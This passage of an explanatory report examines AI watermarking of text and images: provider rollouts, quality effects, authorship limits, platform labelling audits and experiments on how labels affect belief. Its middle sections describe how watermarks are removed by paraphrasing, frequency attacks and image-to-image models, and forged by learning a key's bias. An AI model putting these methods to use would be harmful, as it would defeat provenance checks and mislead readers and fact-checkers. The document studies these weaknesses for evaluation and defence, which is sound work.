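OpenAI had a tool at about the same time but did not release it. In August 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. OpenAI's public reasons, BTW Media reported, were that people could easily get around the watermark and that it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid. In a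 2025 interview, Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, Aaronson added that OpenAI had been wary of offering a public detector because attackers could use it too.

These reasons may all have been sincere, but the commercial one probably mattered. If only one chatbot marks its text, users who want to hide their use of AI can switch to another. A rule for every provider removes much of that disadvantage. OpenAI began to watermark text in 2026 because EU law required a machine-readable mark, although the technical weaknesses remained.

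Anthropic acted first, announcing in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text and contains nothing that identifies the user. By mid-November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 14 of 18 models. By early December, Anthropic had extended them to all 19 listed models, including the old Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

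Anthropic said in August that it watermarks text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this, since watermarking happens while the model writes and doesn't require a separate model for Europe. Someone replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up, so marking everything is the only reliable way to comply.

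OpenAI's decision two months later supports Raschka on the technical point. On 5 October, OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would begin marking text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks, for users on all plans. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. The reply to Raschka still partly holds, because an article written with ChatGPT in New York and published in Paris may carry no mark.

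Both companies restrict their text detectors. Anthropic's is open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own compliance. OpenAI's is initially open only to approved researchers and expert organisations, but the company plans to release the technology as open source. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code allows for this by reserving less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text, for specialists. The restriction hinders attackers and may prevent some false accusations by people who don't understand the error rates. It also leaves most people who read watermarked text with no way to check it.

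### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Critics argue that a company cannot interfere with a model's choice of words without harming its writing. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls this the precision problem. The model should choose each word to best fit the meaning, tone and context, so if a watermark affects that choice, it seems that some sentences must end up with a worse word.

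Anthropic replies that many of these choices were already random. Even without a watermark, a random number determines whether the model in the weather example writes "grey", which it does 40% of the time. The company compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

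The green list does distort a model's word choices, as critics say. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, setting δ to 2 raises the wrong word's chance to about 7% when the wrong word is green and the right word is red. Averaged over all possible lists, the wrong word's chance is about 2.3%. In SynthID-Text's tournament, the average stays at 1%. Researchers call schemes that preserve these average probabilities distortion-free. Google can also run the tournament with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the mark stronger but lowers quality. It chose the distortion-free version for Gemini.

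A company that uses only one key can't average over keys. With a fixed key and a single round, the probability of "overcast" after a particular set of four tokens is 84%, 60% or 36%, depending on the two words' scores. But the scores change whenever the preceding tokens change, so the shifts largely cancel out over a long text. They would not cancel if the same four tokens kept recurring, which could push the model into repeating itself. SynthID-Text therefore leaves a token unmarked if the same four tokens have already set the scores earlier in the response.

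Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even then, their configuration somewhat reduces the variety between responses. Each answer is as good as before, but someone who asks the model the same question 20 times to get fresh ideas may get more similar answers.

Google also tested how the watermark affected quality for Gemini users. It sent a random share of their queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate experiment, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or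 overall quality.

Given these tests, watermarking is very unlikely to noticeably lower the quality of ordinary chatbot answers. The tests are less informative about poems or carefully worded contracts, because a thumbs-up is a crude measure and the side-by-side test used a small model. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, reviewed the main ways of marking text and also concluded that they do not significantly lower its quality.

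The precision argument is therefore weak against a distortion-free watermark. Critics would have to show that random numbers calculated from a key produce worse writing than other random numbers, and they have not explained how that could happen.

### What a mark says about authorship

A text watermark is evidence that a model chose the words. It does not show who had the ideas or did the research, which teachers, editors and courts often want to know.

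A text watermark can show that a model chose the words, but not whether it supplied the ideas. Suppose a student writes an essay in Spanish without help and asks Claude to translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a watermark even though the argument is entirely the student's. A second student asks Claude for a thesis, an outline and supporting evidence, then writes the essay in their own words. That essay carries no watermark. A teacher who relied on the detector would wrongly suspect the first student of letting AI do the thinking and would miss the second.

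The more Claude rewrites a person's text, the stronger the signal. If it corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the detector to find. Anthropic acknowledges that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. ArentFox Schiff warns that the detector could flag a passage that is mostly human work.

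OpenAI describes its own watermark in similar terms. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, the company says a mark can indicate that its system generated or processed part of a passage, but not how much human judgement or creativity went into the passage. The mark also does not establish who owns the text, who is responsible for it or whether it is true.

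Article 50 has an exception for AI that only assists a writer, but Puccetti notes that the Act doesn't define assistance. He suggests that it might cover standard editing and grammar corrections of a human-written text. Translation is harder to classify because the AI writes all the text to express someone else's ideas.

The problem is likely to affect non-native speakers most, because they have more reason to ask a model to translate or polish their work. But watermarking is fairer to them than classifiers in one respect. Dathathri and colleagues point out that classifiers, which look for phrasing typical of AI, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers. A watermark detector compares words with numbers from a secret key, so a plain or formulaic style shouldn't by itself make a false positive more likely. If a detector finds a mark in a non-native speaker's essay,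 a model probably chose many of the words, but that doesn't mean it did the thinking.

As with images, the absence of a watermark proves little, and the detector may also miss one if the text is too short or too predictable.

How much a positive result matters therefore depends on the rule in question. If a school forbids any text that AI has rewritten, a strong watermark is good evidence of a breach. If it only forbids students from having AI do their thinking, the same result is a reason to ask for notes and drafts. The student needs that chance to respond because only the company with the key can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result.

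## Removal, forgery and content that was never marked

Marking can fail in three ways. Somebody can remove a mark, or put a false one on genuine content, or the content can come from a tool that never added a mark. A better watermark makes removal and forgery harder, but it doesn't help with content from tools that don't use it.

### Why any watermark might be removable

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak from strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives a particular set of changes, such as light editing. A strong one survives anything an attacker with limited computing power can do without making the content noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that strong watermarks are impossible, even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which scheme the company uses.

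Their argument starts from what the attacker wants. A student who hands in an AI-written essay doesn't need to preserve its meaning, because any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The detector has a low false-positive rate. Most good answers to a prompt must therefore be unmarked, or the detector would often flag people who wrote their answers themselves.
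2. The attacker can judge quality well enough to tell whether an altered answer is as good as the original.
3. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them preserve the quality. Most changes can fail, because the attacker can discard the failures.
4. A series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and fairly quickly. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on where it started, which mathematicians call mixing.

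If all four hold, an attacker who keeps making changes and rejecting the bad ones ends up with effectively a random good answer. The secret key had no influence on that answer, so the detector will flag it no more often than other unmarked text. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues defend the second premise by pointing out that judging work is usually easier than producing it, and that an attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the answers. They defend the premises about small changes by noting that watermarking also needs many acceptable answers to choose from. An attacker can't vary an answer when it is the only right one, but in that case the company couldn't have marked it.

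They tried the attack on three text watermarks, using a small open model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. Even a detector set to flag one in 20 unmarked texts would have missed a text with any of these final scores. GPT-4 judged the original versions slightly better, with average ratings between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but these ratings covered only texts on which the attack had worked.

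### How the premises held up in experiments

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the premises hold in practice. They used a larger model to write 270 texts with three watermarks, including the green list, and attacked them with seven kinds of automated edit, from replacing single words to rewriting whole documents.

To test mixing, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the text had mixed, leaving no trace of the original answer, the model could only have guessed. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the correct answer in the rest.

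One possible reason is that small edits can't turn one good answer into a very different one without producing bad versions along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning a story like *Star Wars* into one like *The Lord of the Rings*. The story would be a muddle partway through, so an attacker who rejected every bad version would never complete the change.

The premise that quality can be judged automatically also held up poorly. The researchers collected human ratings of 795 altered texts and compared them with those of automated judges. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and such errors add up over hundreds of edits.

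On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Ten volunteers compared samples of these altered texts with the originals and judged only about 40% to be at least as good. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the success rate at 10.5%.

That average somewhat understates the risk, because it covers 21 combinations of watermark and edit, including some that never worked, and a real attacker would try to use the best one. After human review, the best attack on each of the three watermarks succeeded with about 18%, 23% and 49% of texts. The failure to mix means that an attack isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it still can, because a text can lose its watermark while remaining recognisably related to the original.

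However, the attack can be slow. One method of rewriting documents took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better automated judges could make such attacks viable, and the judges they tested are now old. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to promise a permanent watermark, though it doesn't reliably indicate how easily people can remove one today.

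### Tests of SynthID-Text

Ordinary paraphrasing can remove a watermark much more effectively than a long series of random edits. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich ran an existing paraphrasing model on texts of about 1,000 tokens that carried Google's watermark. More than 90% of attempts produced a good paraphrase that the detector, set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, treated as unmarked.

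The same paraphraser succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time against two established versions of the green list. SynthID-Text does worse mainly because it calculates each token's score from that token and the four before it. A score survives only if all five tokens stay the same. If a paraphraser replaces a fraction f of the tokens at random, the share of surviving scores is

(1 − f)⁵

which is about 33% when f is 20%. In a scheme that looks back only one token, the share is (1 − f)², or 64%. The green-list versions were not safe either. When the researchers first studied a large number of marked texts to learn the pattern, they removed those watermarks in 90% and 85% of attempts.

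Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay's *Vaporizer* (2026) seems to contradict this result. Their best paraphraser removed SynthID-Text's mark from only 14% of 100 texts, and the mark of another scheme, Unigram, from 23%. But they counted a removal from SynthID-Text only if the text's score fell below 0.5, the average for unmarked text, so roughly half of all human writing would be counted as still marked.

The results for Unigram show how much the detection threshold matters. After paraphrasing, the highest z-score of any text was 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed every one. The paraphrases lost some of the original meaning, with a similarity score about 13% lower. Translating the texts into another language and back was much less effective at removing the watermark, and left an average z-score above 6.

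Han, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* that paraphrasing and back-translation weaken the watermark. They combined it with a second watermark based on meaning, which raised the F1 detection score by an average of 11.1%. This gain is useful but modest compared with the losses in the ETH Zurich tests.

Omidi, Dong and Wang proved in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (2026) that a detector that averages the scores from all the tournament's rounds becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds increases. Later rounds carry less signal and can dilute the average. The researchers also built an attack that they say completely breaks SynthID-Text without inside access to the model.

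The proof concerns the plain average. SynthID-Text can also use a weighted average, as it did in most of the ETH Zurich tests, or a detector trained on examples, so Google could fix this fault by choosing another scoring rule. A new rule would not restore scores that a paraphraser has already destroyed.

### Attacks on image watermarks

Google tested its image watermark against ordinary edits, not deliberate attempts at removal. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo present an attack designed to remove image watermarks. The attack needs no information about the watermarking scheme and no access to the detector.

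Kassis and Hengartner reasoned that any detector has to look for something it can measure in every picture, and that this signal has to survive cropping and compression. Individual pixels vary too much between pictures for this. They concluded that a robust watermark must change the overall strength of a picture's frequencies, meaning how much of the picture consists of gradual changes in brightness and how much of sharp ones. An attacker who disturbs those frequencies can damage the watermark without knowing what it looks like.

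The attack worked to some degree on all seven schemes tested, and the best detector found only 43% of the marked images afterward. United Nations University reports that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to about 21%, a figure that comes from the attack's developers.

The same article wrongly says that a detection rate below 50% is no better than chance. A detector that guessed at random would flag marked and unmarked images equally often. If a detector finds 43% of marked images and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a positive result is still strong evidence of a mark. The attack makes a negative result uninformative, since most of the attacked images now get one.

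Later tests support the main finding but suggest that the damage varies by watermark. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) repeated the attack on two older watermarks, HiDDeN and StegaStamp. The attack almost erased HiDDeN but left traces of StegaStamp, which hides a stronger signal and lowers picture quality somewhat as a result.

An attacker may not need a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested ordinary AI models that redraw a picture. At a false-positive rate of 1%, GPT-4o reduced detection of one robust watermark to 56%, while UnMarker combined with cropping reduced it to 18%. OpenAI has since added SynthID to its images, so its service would now presumably replace the old watermark with a new one, but a model running on the attacker's own computer need not add one.

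In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny announced that they had reverse-engineered SynthID, and published the code. According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, Aloshdenny had studied images from Gemini to identify frequencies that carry the signal. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan replied that it was incorrect to say the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks. Aloshdenny conceded that the watermark was still there, and that the best result had been to confuse the detector until it could not give a clear answer.

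Google denied systematic removal, and Aloshdenny did not achieve it, so the two accounts are compatible on this point. But for someone who wants a fake photograph to pass as real, making the watermark unreadable works about as well as removing it. Neither account establishes how often the tool works, which would take an independent test on a large set of images.

Many people who spread fakes don't try to remove the watermark. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell, whose hospital stay had led to speculation about his health. The watermark survived even though people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Watermarks can catch careless or hurried deception even if a skilled attacker can defeat them. This advantage may shrink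 as removal becomes easier, and EBU Spotlight notes that tools claiming to remove SynthID are already circulating.

### False marks on genuine content

Removing the watermark from an AI-generated picture makes it one more unmarked picture among billions. Adding a false watermark may do more damage, because people have better reason to trust a detector when it finds a watermark than when it finds none. If a witness films soldiers shooting a civilian and somebody spreads a copy with an AI watermark added, the army can deny the shooting and cite the detector as proof. The witness's best answer would be the original file, ideally with a signed record from the camera.

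Forgery can also hurt the company that owns the watermark. Somebody could write instructions for a crime, add the company's mark and blame its model.

Jovanović and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could forge SynthID-Text's watermark. The attacker collected a watermarked model's answers to 30,000 prompts, learned which words the secret key seemed to make more likely, and used another model to write new text with the same bias. A forgery counted as successful if GPT-4 rated the text as high quality and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% classified it as watermarked.

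| What the attacker faced | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Established green-list schemes | Above 80% |
| A green list that looks back over more tokens | 15% |
| The same, with SynthID-Text's tournament | 9% |
| Full SynthID-Text, which also leaves repeated contexts unmarked | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text, with 90,000 prompts | 15% |
| The same, but with a detector trained on examples | 5% |

Looking back over more tokens makes the watermark harder to forge because long sequences of words seldom recur, so the attacker learns less from each answer. But it also makes SynthID-Text easier to remove by paraphrasing. Making a text watermark harder to forge may therefore make it easier to remove, and the ETH Zurich results suggest that Google's design leans towards preventing forgery. That is probably the right choice if false accusations do more harm than missed watermarks.

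The forgeries also differed statistically from genuine watermarked text. In a test on 2,000 attempts, a second detector designed to detect these differences could usually recognise the forgeries when it had enough text. But the researchers had not adapted their attack to SynthID-Text, so a forger who did might do better.

Image watermarks can be forged too. *WMCopier* (2025) presents a method for forging invisible watermarks on arbitrary images. *UniMark* (2026) measured the risk for IndexMark, a scheme that relies on a fixed secret pattern. An attacker who knew half of the pattern succeeded in 68% of attempts. Punto Informatico points out that anyone who fully decoded SynthID could also add it to real photographs.

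### Open detectors and secrecy

Journalists and ordinary users need access to a detector to benefit from a watermark, and people whose work it has flagged need access to contest the result. But attackers can use the same detector to check their own work. A forger who succeeds in 4% of attempts needs about 25 tries on average to produce one good forgery, and needs the detector to tell which one it is.

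Feedback from the detector also helps attackers remove watermarks. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the average success rate would have risen from 26.1% to 36.4% if the attacker had been able to watch the detector and stop at the best moment. Neither figure accounts for human review of quality.

Keeping a detector private stops some attacks but not all of them, and it also prevents honest users from checking content for a watermark. Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to work without detector feedback because companies were restricting access to their detectors.

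Google's compromise is to limit daily checks with its public detector. Engadget put the limit at about 10 and Xataka's *Google abre SynthID* put it at about 20. Either limit would seriously slow an attack that needs thousands of checks, but a forger who needed only 25 could finish in two or three days.

In principle, a company could make its watermark hard to forge by signing its text with a private key and hiding the signature in the word choices. Anyone could check the signature with a public key, but only the company could create it. Ng and colleagues included such a scheme in their study. They point out that the signature depends on the exact tokens, so even small changes such as paraphrasing can break it, which makes the watermark easy to remove.

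An official checking tool can also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini seemed to repeat its SynthID result for the first file in a chat when users uploaded more files. Someone who checked a marked picture and then a real one could have been told that both were marked. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Fact-checkers can guard against such errors by trying a file with a known answer first, or by checking each file in a new chat.

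### Tools that never mark their output

Someone who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one can use it instead of removing a watermark. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has no such model, but for many purposes open-weight models now provide one.

The developer of an open-weight model can supply a marking program with it, but whoever runs the model can usually leave that program out. A watermark built into the model's weights is harder to avoid, though anyone who has the weights can retrain them, which may remove it.

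*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 systems that generate images. Only 19 (38%) included any machine-readable mark, and eight used an invisible watermark. Nine (18%) put a visible notice in the picture. Many of the companies that used machine-readable marks also ran a search engine or an online platform, which may have given them their own reasons to recognise AI images.

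The same study found that Stability AI used an invisible watermark in its own system, but the researchers could not find it in many other companies' products built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. A developer's promise to watermark images therefore doesn't guarantee that users of its model will receive marked images.

These figures were collected before the EU's marking duty took effect and OpenAI adopted SynthID, so the share of systems that mark their output has probably risen. They also count systems, not images. If a few large services produce most AI images, the share of marked images could be much higher than 38%. Among images meant to deceive, the share could be much lower, because a careful deceiver can choose a tool that adds no mark.

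Xataka tried Google's detector on an obviously AI-generated image shared by an employee of Meta's AI laboratory. The detector found nothing, probably because the image apparently came from neither Gemini nor ChatGPT.

A single company's older files may also be unmarked. OpenAI warns that an image with no detectable mark may still have come from OpenAI, perhaps from an older model or from before the company introduced provenance signals. A company can't later add marks to the copies that people have already saved.

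### What a scan result is worth

How far to trust a detector depends partly on what people use it to check. Suppose it finds 99% of marked images and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. If s is the share of images that carry a mark, the chance that a flagged image really has one is

0.99s / [0.99s + 0.001(1 − s)]

| Share of images that carry a mark | Chance that a flagged image has one |
|---|---|
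| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 15 in 100 | 99% |

At one in 1,000, about half of all alarms are false, so a platform that scans everything should not punish users based on one alarm. An alarm is stronger evidence for a newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures, because a larger share of those pictures are likely to be marked.

A clean result raises a different problem, since the detector can't find marks that were never there. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, and half of those come from tools that mark their output. The detector misses one or two of the 150 marked images and finds no mark in nearly all of the 150 unmarked AI images and the 700 real ones. About 851 images come back clean, and about 151 of them are AI-made, so a clean scan lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 30% to about 18%.

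A perfect detector would hardly change this, because most of the remaining AI images have no mark. The next table keeps the same 300 AI images and 700 real ones but varies how many AI images are marked and how many of those marks the detector finds. The 21% figure is the reported detection rate for SynthID after the UnMarker attack, and the table assumes everyone used that attack.

| Share of AI images that carry a mark | Share of marks found | Chance of AI after a clean scan |
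|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 4% |
| 20% | 99% | 26% |
| 50% | 21% | 28% |

Wider adoption would thus raise the value of a clean scan far more than a small gain in accuracy would. Writing in *Time*, Ziv (2026) warned in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools could create false confidence in content marked as genuine. The arithmetic supports a similar worry about clean scans, especially for a picture that someone had a motive to fake. The person who made it could have used a tool that doesn't add a mark, or removed the mark afterwards, and either would move the result towards the bottom rows of the table.

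Forgery would make positive results less reliable in the same way. In the example with 1,000 images, the detector correctly flags about 149 AI images and wrongly flags about one real image. If forgers added marks to only seven of the 700 real images, the detector would wrongly flag about eight. Those seven would probably be pictures that somebody badly wanted others to disbelieve.

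## Whether labels reach people and change what they believe

A hidden mark helps viewers only if a platform detects it and shows a label that people notice and understand. Auditors have tested platforms by uploading AI content and counting the labels that appear. Researchers have studied how people respond by showing them the same content with and without a label.

### One video's route to a viewer

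In October 2025, journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social media platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

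A video like this can lose the information about its origin at five points:

1. The generator may not add a mark. Sora's app added credentials in 2025, but the version for software developers did not.
2. The user's copy may lose the mark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while the browser's "Save as" command produced a file without them.
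3. The platform may not look for that kind of mark.
4. The platform may read the mark but show no label, or put the label where few people look.
5. The viewer may miss the label or misunderstand it.

If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time and the failures were independent, the information would reach viewers for only about a third of videos (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). If a viewer then downloads the video and reposts it on another platform, the mark may no longer be there to detect.

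The third step can fail for simple technical reasons. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, describes failures of this kind in early 2026. Meta's generator used an ordinary metadata field to record that an image was AI-made, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA record. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places.

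### What the audits found

The publication Indicator carried out a larger audit in October 2025. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the results of a repeat in March 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested files from ten AI tools in September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026).

| Audit | What the auditors uploaded | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
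| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

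Labelling has probably improved, although the audits used different generators and platforms. When Indicator repeated its audit, every platform except Instagram did better. By September, Instagram had the highest labelling rate of the four platforms tested and labelled every file from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But YouTube, which had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, did not label the one OpenAI video in September, and TikTok did not label either OpenAI file.

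In December 2025 Meta said it could not always label every AI video, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). This limit applies to videos without any mark, but it explains few of the failures in September, because 15 of the 17 test files carried signals that free tools could detect.

These upload tests are the easy case, because the auditors did not try to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people, searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and some terms about AI. They examined 500 of the posts by hand and found 75 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic.

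Of the 43 deepfakes the researchers found through the political and other high-risk search terms, 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The result still suggests that platforms miss a larger share of high-risk deepfakes than the upload tests imply, perhaps because the people who post them remove the marks or use tools that add none. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post only if it showed clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

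### Whether people notice the label

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the description. In an earlier audit, AI Forensics reported that TikTok users often disclosed AI use in a long list of hashtags. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 people, many of whom had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them.

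Most experiments are poor tests of whether people notice labels, because researchers put the label where participants can hardly miss it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed a warning by itself for at least five seconds before a video. They acknowledge that real labels are often subtler and may work less well. The effects described below are therefore probably larger than the same labels would have on people scrolling through a feed.

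In an experiment with 105 people, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not affect how much people engaged with the images.

### Whether people believe the content less

Labels reduce belief, but usually not by much. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans for *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. They said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

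Averaged across wordings, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.21 would move a reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and the "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27.

The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, whether or not they think it is accurate. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which people engaged less with labelled content. If that is common, it gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and creators add roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

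Headlines show a similar pattern. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had much the same effect whether headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them.

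### Whether people are less persuaded

A message can persuade readers even when they doubt its source. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

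The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of people shown the AI label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as people who saw no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could have had a small effect, but it almost certainly did not cancel most of the persuasion.

This is a weaker criticism of labels than it may seem, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is still sound if a machine wrote it. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust of AI, and the data come from 2024. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. The label made people rate the text as less accurate and take less interest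 in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

Some people rely on a fabricated confession even after a warning gives them reason to disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of the people who saw no warning judged the official guilty because of the video. Among those warned that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. In a control group that saw a version with the incriminating words obscured, 10.4% did.

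Some of those people may not have believed the warning. But in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 participants who were warned and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty. A third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, gave a similar result.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested small groups with a fictional story, and they say they can't rule out that participants treated the deepfake as a clue in it. Spearing and colleagues tested 1,250 people in each of two experiments and also found that a warning reduced a deepfake's influence without eliminating it. Even a warning combined with information that the supposed witness had fraud convictions only roughly halved the effect. Their scenario was fictional too, so their participants might also have treated the deepfake as a clue.

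### Whether people trust unlabelled content more

If a platform labels some items, people may assume it has checked the others. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. They first found it with warnings on disputed news, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persisted when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

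Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts, divided equally between true and false claims and between AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images. The table compares the second and third groups with the first.

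| | AI-generated image | Human-made image |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | People believed it less | No significant change |
| **False claim** | People believed it less | People believed it more |

Only the bottom-left cell shows the effect labels are meant to have, and that effect was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Labels also made people more likely to accept false claims that came with real photographs, such as old pictures presented as new (bottom right). Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although this result only just reached statistical significance.

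That overall result depends on the equal mix of posts. The researchers could not find enough true claims with realistic AI images on fact-checking sites, so they wrote new captions for images from false posts. If true claims with such images are rare in real feeds, the harm in the top-left cell matters less than the experiment suggests. The harm in the bottom-right cell is more worrying because misleading uses of real photographs are common.

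Altay and Gilardi also looked for an implied truth effect, using headlines, and found no significant change in how people rated the unlabelled ones. People may treat a missing label on a photograph differently from one on a headline, but neither study tested this. The evidence that AI labels produce the effect is therefore mixed, and the support comes mainly from one large experiment with images.

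### When a label answers the wrong question

Unlike a "Misleading" label, a "Made with AI" label describes how somebody produced an image rather than what the image leads people to believe. A charity might receive an AI label for using an AI illustration in an accurate appeal, while a real photograph of a flood in another country receives none when somebody passes it off as local news.

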